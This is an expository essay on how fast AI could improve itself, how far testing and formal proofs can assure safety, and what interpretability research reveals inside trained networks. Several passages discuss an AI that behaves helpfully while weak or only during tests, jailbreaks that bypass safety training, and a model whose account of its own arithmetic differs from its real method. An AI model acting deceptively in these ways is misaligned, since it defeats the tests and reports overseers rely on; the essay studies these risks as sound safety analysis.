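Suppose s starts at 10,000 researcher-years, the work of 2,000 people over five years. T is then 0.0069 years, or about 2.5 days, for a project with enough hardware to run a million emulated researchers, and about seven years for one that can run only a thousand. Ten doublings would let either project run about a thousand times as many researchers on its original hardware. The larger project would get there in 25 days and the smaller one in about 70 years, even though their ems are equally good.

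Research usually gets harder as the easy improvements run out, so suppose instead that e grows only as the square root of s. For the larger project, the first doubling of s takes about three days, which is hardly any slower, but each doubling takes 1.4 times as long as the one before. Running a thousand times as many researchers requires twenty doublings of s instead of ten, which takes about 20 years instead of 25 days. If e grows faster than s, each doubling is quicker than the last until something outside the model stops this. Shulman noted that steady doubling requires a very specific relationship between e and s.

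The model leaves out several things that would slow the fastest case. An em can only be simplified so far. If switching to simpler neurons saves a factor of 250, that is only about eight doublings of e. Each cheaper design also needs months of testing for faults in how the em learns. Running the em at a hundred times normal speed could fit three months of testing into about a day, but it would use a hundred times the hardware. Hardware is the biggest obstacle, because at Schons's figure of 20,000 graphics processors per em, a million ems would need 20 billion of them. The fast case is plausible only if computing becomes far cheaper before the first em works.

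Shulman thought a government could supply the hardware by handing over much of its country's server capacity. He thought a private company could raise the money by selling books, music and computer games made by fast brain emulations, without telling customers who had made them. He expected governments to take over any such company they noticed.

Hanson replied that the argument rested on "a basic economic confusion" about opportunity cost, the value of what one gives up by using a resource in a particular way. Suppose an em costs $10,000 a year to run and other companies would pay $200,000 a year to hire it. A project that keeps the em for its own research gives up that $200,000, so its research costs as much as it would cost a rival who hired the em. Owning ems makes the project rich, but anyone else with money can also pay for research. Hanson argued that if companies gained a great advantage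 by buying from themselves at cost, they would form large cooperatives to do so. In practice, conglomerates are often less efficient than separate firms.

Yudkowsky answered that the project would get its ems wholesale while everyone else paid retail, but this ignores the rent it would lose by using them itself. Shulman gave a better reply, that the project might not rent out its ems at all. Selling them could give away the design, so the project might make more money by improving them in private first. Miller observed that a rival with good prospects could raise all the capital it wanted. Until ems were for sale, though, it could spend that capital only on human researchers. Hanson's objection applies once there is an open market for ems, but Shulman was describing the period before that. The length of that period depends partly on how quickly the design leaks.

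### Search without insight

Shulman's emulated researchers would still be skilled people looking for better designs. Natural selection has no foresight and no theory of brains, yet it produced brains, which greatly increased the speed of innovation. In "Surprised by Brains", a post from the 2008 debate, Yudkowsky imagined two observers who have watched evolution for billions of years but have never seen intelligence. One predicts that brains will eventually design complex machines within centuries. The other finds this ridiculous, because evolution has always taken vastly longer and nothing in the record suggests that anything could be so much faster. Yudkowsky's point was that the second observer would be badly wrong despite reading the past sensibly.

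Hanson drew a different lesson from the same history. Useful genes rarely pass from one species to another, so chimpanzees could not acquire whatever had given humans their advantage. Among humans, innovations spread by imitation and conversation, which limits how much the first group to find one can gain. On this view, a blind search can cause a sudden change, but one party keeps the benefit to itself only if others cannot copy the innovation.

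Selection among ems could work very quickly because they would spread by copying files instead of raising children. Shulman pointed out that in a crowded market, where most ems earn barely enough to rent their hardware, a slightly more productive kind of em could outbid the rest and eventually replace them all.

Somebody could also breed ems deliberately, by changing a thousand copies at random and keeping the best. If the random changes typically raise or lower productivity by 1 per cent, the best of the thousand will be about 3.2 per cent better than the original, and 22 rounds will double its productivity. Real progress would probably be slower, because most random changes to a working brain are likely to do harm and the breeders could easily pick the wrong copy after a short test. They would learn nothing about how the improved em worked, and they might alter what it cared about without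 noticing.

Starting without a brain to copy would take far more computing. Bostrom estimated that rerunning the evolution of intelligence would take between 10³⁰ and 10⁴⁰ FLOPS-years, where one FLOPS-year is the work of a computer that does one arithmetic operation a second for a year. A commenter in the reading group calculated that $500 billion would buy only about 10²⁰ FLOPS-years. The commenter also listed shortcuts that evolution lacks. Gradient descent might reduce the computing needed by up to ten orders of magnitude, and testing each creature for an hour instead of a lifetime might reduce it by another five.

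Gradient descent did turn out to be an enormous shortcut. The largest training runs of 2026 probably used around 10²⁷ operations, or about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOPS-years, which is ten orders of magnitude below Bostrom's lower figure. The comparison favors gradient descent, since these networks learned from human writing, which evolution did not have.

The reading group also discussed whether anyone would foresee the result. One commenter thought so, because a breeder who selects for high scores on an intelligence test always knows the latest score. Another replied that the search might find a change that made it ten thousand times faster, and could then pass human ability before anyone noticed.

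Hanson and Yudkowsky both respected Eurisko, an earlier program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that could modify its own rules. But its progress slowed, and it could not improve itself very far. Lenat concluded that it had too little knowledge, and Hanson agreed. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2011 that Lenat's later project, Cyc, had a large store of knowledge and had not taken off either. Language models are a better test of self-improvement because they have far more knowledge than either program and can write code.

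### AI systems that work on AI

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better successors, which then do the same. In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any human at designing machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". AI developers now use their models heavily in research, though people still direct the work.

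In October 2026 Google found little sign of an explosion. Its safety report on one of its models, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), states that AI research and development has not accelerated significantly from end to end. Parts of the work are becoming automated, but people remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that the company's internal index of capabilities had risen steadily. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

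AI nevertheless wrote more than 75 per cent of the production code at Google DeepMind, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). About 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people. Faster programming speeds up research only to the extent that programming was holding it up. If writing code takes half of a project's time and AI makes that ten times faster, the project still takes 55 per cent as long as before. Even instant coding would only halve the time, because people would still have to choose experiments and wait for training runs to finish.

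In an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities. His remark and the October report can both be right. The term covers any help AI gives in designing, training and debugging its successors, and such help can be important without raising the overall pace, for example if the remaining problems are getting harder. Google may also have gained more from AI in the weeks after the report. But Kavukcuoglu was speaking for a company whose parent plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure this year, and an interview is weaker evidence than a measured trend.

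METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks at roughly twice the earlier pace, which faster growth in compute did not explain. METR tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to help from AI. On those figures, the pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

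The estimate depends heavily on how the tests are analysed, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9. It falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other laboratories, which brings it closer to Google's finding. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Salvaggio notes that Anthropic commissioned the work and was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers, so it intends to keep at least some useful methods secret.

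What happens next depends mostly on diminishing returns, as in Shulman's model. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the pace from rising further. He thinks a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. A doubled pace is still far short of a doubling of knowledge every 2.5 days, and one change in pace is not enough to determine the shape of a curve.

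Tests of research skill also suggest that the models are still far from mastering research. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks from about 60 AI researchers. The model starts each task with a working baseline, and its score is the percentage of the gap between that baseline and a perfect result that it closes. For instance, if the baseline solves 11 per cent of problems and the model reaches 74 per cent, it has closed 71 per cent of the gap. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of 13 models, averaged 29.7 per cent. No model averaged more than 6.2 per cent on tasks about pre-training, the first stage of training.

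The low pre-training scores may exaggerate the weakness where a perfect result means zero loss on ordinary text, since not even an ideal network could achieve that. Other tests have measurement problems too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) report that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure.

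### Jumps in language models

Researchers have argued for years about whether larger language models gain abilities suddenly. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. For example, successively larger GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until one with 13 billion weights did clearly better.

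Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how the models were scored. Suppose an answer has ten symbols and a model gets each one right with probability p. If only a perfect answer counts, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 lifts its score from 0.1 per cent to 11 per cent, and a further rise to 0.95 lifts it to 60 per cent. Steady improvement in p therefore shows up as almost no progress followed by a rapid rise. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for GPT-3's arithmetic, the sharp jumps largely became smooth curves.

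Wei answered that for many tasks people want the exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 can't use a half-right reply. His point is valid, and it resembles Hanson's about ems, since smooth improvement in the parts can suddenly make the whole useful. But Schaeffer and colleagues had shown that such a jump need not surprise someone who knows which smooth quantity to watch and how good it has to be. Nobody yet knows which quantity to watch for an em, or what level it must reach.

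A more recent jump took place over a few months on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive games whose rules and goals the player has to work out by playing. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading models scored under 1 per cent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup. Broad measures of ability changed much less over the same period. Google's internal index kept to a steady rate, and even METR's estimate for Anthropic was only that the pace had doubled.

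Both can be true, because a single test responds to only a narrow range of ability. A common way to model this, which Epoch AI uses for its own index, is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

P is the score on a test, C is the model's general ability, D is the difficulty of the test and a sets how sharply the score responds to ability. If a is 1, a model scores 1 per cent when C is 4.6 below D and 70 per cent when C is 0.85 above D. If C rises at a constant rate, passing the first point in March and the second eight months later in November, the score is about 0.004 per cent eight months before March and 99.8 per cent eight months after November. Almost all of the change in the score happens within a short period, although C never rises faster. A broad index combines many tests of different difficulty, so some are always in the middle of their rise while others have barely started or have finished.

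These two scores are too few to establish whether general ability rose steadily or suddenly. Some of the gain may also be specific to the test, because developers can train for the skills it measures once they know what those are. Scores also depend on the test setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent when the testers used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models, although the model's underlying ability had not changed.

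The index's steadiness is of little use to anyone who depends on one particular ability. A company that needed software to navigate unfamiliar programs could have seen useless results for years and then had a capable system within eight months. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent on the standard ARC-AGI-3 setup, so two rival companies had crossed the same threshold by the end of November.

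## What an understood design would add to safety, and what it would not

Sudden improvements make tests of a system less reliable, because a result from before the change may not hold afterwards. Yudkowsky thought that builders with a theory of their system could rely on something stronger than tests. How much stronger depends on what they can establish from the theory and what they have to assume.

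### Tests and derivations

Suppose a heating engineer designs a controller that reads a room's temperature once a minute and runs the heater for the next minute only if the room is below 22 degrees. The heater can warm the room by at most half a degree a minute. The engineer wants to know whether the room could ever reach 22.5 degrees.

She could record the temperature for a whole winter, or work out the answer. If a reading is below 22 degrees, the heater adds at most half a degree before the next reading, so the room stays below 22.5. If a reading is 22 or higher, the heater stays off and the room gets no warmer. A room that starts below 22.5 degrees will therefore always stay below that temperature.

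This derivation covers every winter night, including nights colder than any she has recorded. But it assumes that the thermometer is accurate, that the switch works and that only the heater warms the room. In July the sun also warms the room, and the temperature can pass 22.5 degrees. She could not predict this from her winter records, but anyone who reads the derivation can see that it does not apply in July.

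Tests still provide evidence, and statisticians can calculate how much. If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is:

(1 − p)^n

The chance of seeing no failures in n trials falls to 5 per cent when the failure rate, p, is about 3/n. A system that fails once in 1,000 trials would get through 3,000 trials without a failure only about 5 per cent of the time. After 3,000 clean trials, the testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. A system that makes a million decisions a day could still fail up to 1,000 times a day at that rate. To lower the limit to one in a million, the testers would need three million clean trials.

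Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening. They conclude that it probably fails less than once per million miles. That is a little generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles would have a 37 per cent chance of covering that distance without one. The 95 per cent upper confidence limit is about three failures per million miles.

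The calculation also requires the trials to be independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and tried 100 small variations of each. If all the variations of a scenario pass or fail together, the 3,000 tests count as only 30 independent trials, and the limit rises from 0.1 per cent to about 10 per cent.

A more serious problem is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which people test a system and those in which they use it. Suppose the testers left out a kind of situation that makes up 1 per cent of real use, and the system always fails in it. Its true failure rate is then at least 1 per cent, ten times the limit, and more tests of the same kind would not reveal it. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Magical Categories* retells an old story, possibly a legend, about researchers who trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It did well on photographs they had kept back for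 testing but failed when the army tried it. The network had learned to recognise the weather, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers of powerful AI should assume such shifts will happen, because the AI itself will change the world around it. Even self-driving cars may change how other people drive, who may become more aggressive around them once they are used to them. Some users also look for failures. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. A sufficiently capable system might even recognise a test and behave well only during it.

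Knowing something about a design can reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a car has two pedestrian detectors, and 3,000 trials of each show that it misses fewer than one pedestrian in 1,000. If the two fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian less than about once in a million times. Testing the car as a whole to that standard would take three million trials. But the saving depends on the detectors failing independently, and they might not, because thick fog might make both fail at once.

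### Values when weak and values when strong

The shift that most worried Yudkowsky was an increase in the AI's own power, which testers cannot easily arrange. In "Wrapping Up", one of the posts collected by Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson summarised the worry as being that an AI's "values as seen when weak say little about its values when strong". A weak AI that depends on people has reason to be helpful whether or not it cares about them, so its behaviour would not reveal whether it cares until it could manage without them.

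The AI's values might also change as it improved itself. In "What I Think, If Not Why", Yudkowsky expected that, by default, researchers with shallow insight would build an AI that improved itself haphazardly, and that some of the changes would alter its values. Eventually the AI would become skilled enough to prevent further drift, and it would keep whatever values it had by then.

Yudkowsky wanted a design whose builders could guarantee that its values would survive a billion successive changes. Testing could not provide that guarantee. If each change had a one-in-a-billion chance of altering the AI's values, the chance that at least one would do so would be 63 per cent. To keep the total risk below 5 per cent, the risk from each change would have to be below about one in 20 billion. By the formula above, confirming this by testing would take about 60 billion trials without a failure for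 every change. Even a guarantee from the design would cover only how the AI chose its actions, not what happened as a result.

Hanson thought ordinary caution might be enough. He compared AI developers to people who raise pit bulls, who should have to show that they can pay for any injuries their dogs cause. Developers and their insurers would test for the kinds of harm they feared and slow down if necessary, and he saw no clear reason why they could not keep testing as their systems approached human ability. In a 2019 interview, summarised in *Conversation with Robin Hanson on AI risk and forecasting*, he still expected clear signs of trouble before it was too late. He also thought that useful safety work usually starts from concrete designs. At the time, he expected AI to take at least another century, but concrete designs now exist.

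Gradual progress strengthens Hanson's position, because developers can correct a fault in one system before they build the next. This should work well for faults that grow with ability, but less well for an AI that behaves helpfully until it can gain more by doing something else, because its record would show no faults before that point, however slowly it got there. Insurance is also limited, because an insurer cannot pay out more than it owns and so has little financial reason to care how far a catastrophe exceeds that amount.

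Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed partly about speed. Yudkowsky imagined an AI rising within weeks, which would leave no time for careful testing. Hanson said that if the rise took two years and others noticed the AI after one, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that past projects had kept secrets for two years.

### Grown, not crafted

Yudkowsky made this argument before deep learning took over the field. He and Nate Soares now apply it to trained networks, which they describe as grown. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* attributes recent progress in AI to growing systems rather than to understanding intelligence better. Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI (2025), lists "grown, not crafted" among the core ideas it wants the public to adopt.

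No single person understands all of a large program, even one written by hand, because thousands of programmers may contribute to it. But somebody wrote each line for a reason, and a colleague can usually work out what it was. Nobody chose a network's individual weights for such reasons, so people can only try to understand them through interpretability work after training.

An understood design would not solve the whole problem, even in MIRI's view. In the comments on its appeal for donations, an employee speaking only for himself said he understood Yudkowsky's position to be that making a very powerful AI safe would be hard even if people built it from "nuts and bolts that you thoroughly understand". On this view, growing the AI instead gives people even less reason for confidence.

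Critics in the same discussion objected that this does not show the result would be fatal. They could imagine an AI that was unsafe without killing everyone, or one that cared about nothing and worked as an ordinary tool. They have a point, because builders who cannot explain their system lack grounds for predicting either disaster or success. Soares and Yudkowsky need a further premise about which goals a powerful AI is likely to have. The employee supplied one, saying that it is many orders of magnitude easier to make a powerful AI that does not care about human flourishing than one that does. If that is right, ignorance is dangerous because builders would be aiming at a very small target they cannot see. If training on human writing and judgements makes good behaviour much more likely than that, the danger is smaller, though builders still could not derive the behaviour in advance.

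### Guaranteed safe AI

Other researchers have tried to recover the safeguard without waiting for a complete theory of intelligence. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, has called for AI that is provably beneficial to people. He proposes machines that aim to satisfy human preferences but start out uncertain what those preferences are, which gives them a reason to ask questions and to let people switch them off. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Russell wrote with 16 other researchers, sets out a more general scheme.

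Dalrymple and colleagues define a guaranteed safe system as one that comes with a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and the safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier shows that the system meets the specification if the world model is correct. If nobody can find a full proof, the verifier may instead give an upper limit on the probability of harm. In the heating example, the specification is that the room stays below 22.5 degrees, the world model includes the heater's maximum power and the absence of other heat sources, and the verifier is whoever checks the engineer's reasoning.

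The verifier can sometimes do this without knowing how an AI thinks. An opaque AI can write a program together with a proof that the program is correct, and small, well-understood software can check the proof. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one, which may take an enormous search. Suppose a controller halves the error in a machine's position at every step. An AI might propose the square of the error as a measure of progress. Anyone can confirm that this quantity shrinks to a quarter of its value at each step, which proves that the machine settles at its target position. The proof is valid regardless of how the AI found the measure or whether the AI is trustworthy.

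Dalrymple later pursued this approach through a programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research. The original plan, published in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. He hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies what it does. The programme's new director, Ammann, judges in an updated plan, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), that timely international agreement of this kind has become less likely. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

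It also dropped its plan to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without ARIA's help. The £18 million set aside for training went towards software tools for modelling and proof. He suggested a verified firewall as a first demonstration, which would control the network traffic allowed through connections in systems such as power grids and air traffic control. ARIA's funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, invites proposals for further applications, though ARIA expects to support only a few. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Its early targets are software and control systems, which are much narrower than a general-purpose AI acting in the world.

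### What a proof leaves out

The seL4 microkernel shows how much a proof can achieve. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls how other programs use the processor and memory. In 2009 seL4's developers completed a computer-checked proof that its roughly 9,000 lines of code meet its specification. This ruled out whole classes of common errors, such as a program writing past the end of its allotted memory. Ammann reports that verified components including seL4 later withstood sustained attacks by security testers in a programme run by DARPA, the American defence research agency. The test systems included a helicopter with people on board.

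The original proof assumed that the processor, some low-level code and the compiler, which translates source code into instructions for the processor, all worked correctly. In 2018 researchers disclosed flaws in many common processors that could let one program read another's secret data. A proof about a program cannot rule out such a leak if it assumes the processor works correctly. Ammann adds that outsiders need a way to confirm that a proof applies to the system in use and not a different version.

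Engineers meet the same difficulty with physical structures. Dalrymple and colleagues cite figures showing that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later helped to bring the rate below 0.4 per cent per decade. Better steel and regular inspection presumably helped too. But theory did not remove the risk. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State opened in July 1940 and collapsed that November in a wind of about 40 miles an hour. Its designers had calculated that it would withstand much stronger winds, but they treated the wind as a steady push and left out the way a flexible deck can twist in it, drawing in more energy with every twist.

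A world model for a general-purpose AI would have to leave out far more than one for a firewall. Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to cover every effect of the AI that matters to the specification, and to err on the side of caution where possible. A firewall's model mostly has to describe network traffic and the machine that handles it, but a model for an AI that advises a government or runs a company would have to describe how people and markets respond to what the AI does.

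Writing the specification is at least as difficult. A broken heater keeps the room below 22.5 degrees, so it can meet the engineer's specification without giving her the comfortable room she wants. She can fix this by adding a minimum temperature. A rule that an AI must never harm anyone cannot be corrected so simply. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that such a rule needs formal definitions of harm and causation, neither of which is easy to supply in general. People also disagree about which risks are acceptable. Ammann treats this as a problem for social science as well as mathematics, and the programme's plans include research on how to collect and combine people's preferences.

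The seL4 proof took people roughly 20 years of combined work, including the tools they had to build, and Ammann notes that the effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. AI systems can now produce long computer-checked proofs in a small fraction of the time, but someone still has to read the specification and decide whether it describes the right behaviour. Ammann writes that as proofs get longer and easier to produce, trust concentrates in the specifications and assumptions, which people need to examine carefully.

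When an AI can produce proofs quickly, a careless specification may even become more dangerous. Dalrymple says a proof checker is much harder for an AI to cheat than an ordinary set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case, but this applies only to the property somebody wrote down. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and an AI can correctly prove that it does. A programmer would probably notice the mistake while spending months on the proof, but might not if the proof arrived in a minute.

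### Whether the safeguard was ever available

Developers who chose opaque networks gave up a safeguard only if they could have built an understood system of similar ability. Deep Blue, a hand-written chess program, was an understood system that outperformed people, but it could only play chess. Even in chess, the strongest programs now use trained networks to evaluate positions.

Parts of a theory of intelligence do exist. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable* gives the example of how to choose between a simple explanation and one that fits the evidence better. One precise answer is to prefer the explanation that allows the shortest message stating both the explanation and the evidence. This defines good reasoning but provides no practical way to do it, because there are far too many possible explanations to try. No computer could carry out the most general form of the calculation exactly.

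The same essay concedes that attempts to understand intelligence led to years of dead ends. MIRI worked mainly on technical research from 2000 until about 2022. The employee who explained Yudkowsky's position thought MIRI's theoretical work on agents had been very successful and had shaped how others think about them. But he said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing. One critic argued hand-written symbolic AI would never have led to anything powerful. Another commenter replied that many methods lie between symbolic rules and deep learning, such as automatic searches for short programs. Nobody knows what those methods would have achieved with the money and computing power that went into neural networks, and they have not yet produced anything close to a modern language model.

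On this evidence, developers had no finished alternative, and they chose not to wait for one that might have taken decades and might never have worked. A company that needs something narrower, such as a firewall or a heating controller, can still choose one that engineers understand and have verified.

Soares and Yudkowsky would probably accept much of this, since they think a mature science of intelligence is possible but still far off. They therefore want governments to first stop the race to build superintelligent AI, leaving time for that science to develop.

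## How much of a trained network can be understood after it is built

Researchers could also develop a science of intelligence by studying networks that already exist. A cook who learns how yeast works only after years of baking can still use that knowledge the next time cold weather slows the dough. An explanation of a network would likewise be just as useful if someone worked it out after training. The opacity of trained networks might therefore be temporary.

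Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described in an April 2025 essay what developers could gain from understanding their models better. They can find a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training, only by trying it. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and identify any dangerous knowledge it contains. He added that opacity keeps AI out of many financial and safety-critical uses, because nobody can fully set the limits of its behaviour.

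### An open machine full of unlabelled numbers

Researchers have much better access to networks than to brains. Even the best recordings of a mouse brain miss nearly all of its neurons, but researchers can inspect everything in a network, including every activation, which is the output of a unit for a particular input. They can also pause the network partway through a calculation, change one activation and let it continue. An animal's brain can't be returned to an exact earlier state, but researchers can run a network twice on the same input, with the random choices in its output switched off, and attribute any difference to the change they made.

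The numbers are hard to interpret because most units respond to several seemingly unrelated things. Researchers suspect the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a pattern of activity across many units.

For example, two units can represent three concepts if the pattern for dogs is (1, 0), the pattern for tax is (−0.5, 0.87) and the pattern for Tuesday is (−0.5, −0.87). The first unit gives −0.5 for both tax and Tuesday, so nobody can tell them apart from that unit alone. One can test for tax by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the tax pattern and adding the results. The total is roughly 1 if the input is about tax and roughly −0.5 if it is about dogs or Tuesday. This works as long as few concepts occur together, but if all three do, their patterns add up to zero.

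### Finding the features

Researchers call a pattern of this kind a feature, especially if it stands for something a person can name. They don't know a real network's features in advance, so they train a second network to look for them. A common choice is a sparse autoencoder. It turns the list of activations, x, into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and then tries to rebuild the activations from those strengths. Its training minimises:

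‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ|

Here x̂ is the rebuilt list. The first term penalises errors in x̂, the second pushes most of the strengths to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. In the example above, a good autoencoder would replace the two activations for tax with a single feature of strength 1. Researchers then read the passages on which each feature is strongest and label it.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) used a related tool to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight model. The tool imitates the calculations that the model performs on each word separately, using 30 million features in place of the model's own units. For attention, which moves information between words, the researchers copied the patterns from the original model, so their method cannot explain why the model draws on one word and not another. The imitation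 also makes mistakes, which they corrected by adding terms that nobody can interpret.

### Tracing a circuit and testing it

When Lindsey and colleagues asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". To find out whether it had memorised that answer or identified the state first, they worked backwards from the answer. If the attention patterns and correction terms stay fixed, a feature's direct effect on a later one is its strength multiplied by the weight of the connection. They discarded the small contributions, grouped related features by hand and drew a diagram of what remained. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin", though a shortcut that skipped Texas also contributed.

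The diagram describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the real model. Lindsey and colleagues tested it by changing the real model's activations. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capitals of other states. They also asked the same question about Oakland to find the features for California. When they replaced the Texas features with these, the model answered "Sacramento".

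Lindsey and colleagues chose the labels and groups before they measured these effects, so they could not adjust the explanation to fit the results. Some of the internal checks are weaker than they look, because the technique fixes activations in the earlier layers, which guarantees that certain effects will match the diagram. The technique does not guarantee a match for the model's final answers, and the researchers treat those answers as the most important evidence.

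Researchers using the method can also find that their expectations were wrong. The team expected the model to write rhyming verse one word at a time and choose a rhyme only at the end of the line. After a line ending in "grab it", they found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the next line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit".

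### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing out any steps, although nobody gave it a procedure for addition. Lindsey and colleagues traced its answer to two parallel paths.

One path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 activates a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 works like an entry in a memorised table and activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together the paths give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The estimate can be off by as much as 4 without changing the answer, since numbers with the same last digit are ten apart.

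This method differs from both the one taught in schools and the trigonometric one used by the small modular-addition network. But when the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its explanation was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. They traced its answer again in this longer conversation and found the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the mismatch arises because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, whereas gradient descent shaped its method of adding without such explanations as a guide.

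The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in text that contained no written sums. It was active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period of about 39 minutes began at minute 6 and so ended at minute 45, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, just before the year. The journal began in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus the volume number, in this case 1995. When the researchers swapped in the feature for 9 plus 9, the model predicted 1998. Someone who had tested the model only on arithmetic would have had no reason to expect that a fault in its addition could put wrong dates in a bibliography. The researchers do not yet know how the model recognises that a citation calls for addition.

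### How much the method covers

Lindsey and colleagues report that their diagrams gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published come from that quarter, and even in those cases the diagrams capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Some explanations are also only partly clear. The researchers asked the model which other symptom to check in a pregnant patient with high blood pressure. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition that the prompt had not named, became active, and the model's answer was disturbed vision. When the researchers suppressed those features, the answer changed to appetite, which fits another diagnosis the model had represented. For a man with fatigue and swollen ankles, the answer was chest pain, partly because of features for a sudden heart problem. But the diagram did not clearly show which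 of his symptoms had activated those features.

The work is also slow. Anthropic's research summary *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that it takes a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words. Current models often reason over thousands of words. If the effort grew in proportion to length, 5,000 words of reasoning would take several hundred hours, a hundred times as long as a 50-word prompt.

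A safety inspector needs to understand more of a network than a scientist does, because a scientist can learn something from each success, while an inspector wants to know that the unexplained parts contain nothing dangerous. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a dangerous mechanism, and an inspection would find it one time in four. If the inspection finds nothing, the chance of danger falls only to 7.7 per cent. If the inspection would find it 99 times in 100, the chance falls to about 0.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues give no detection rate for their method, but they warn that it would very probably miss important dangers and that finding nothing should change people's minds only a little.

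### Whether features are useful

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on the practical task of detecting harmful user requests, including those disguised with a jailbreak. They reasoned that if the autoencoders found the concepts the model really used, a detector built from a few of their features should ignore irrelevant details and keep working on unfamiliar prompts.

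The researchers compared the method with a linear probe, one of the simplest tools available. A probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and raises an alarm if the total is high enough. The researchers set its weights using about 4,000 labelled prompts. They then tested both methods on 3,850 prompts from different collections, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data for either method. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters.

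The probe separated harmful prompts from harmless ones nearly perfectly, even when the prompts were unfamiliar. No single autoencoder feature could separate them, even in the training data. A group of about 20 features could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. A probe that used the activations rebuilt by the autoencoders also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoders had lost relevant information.

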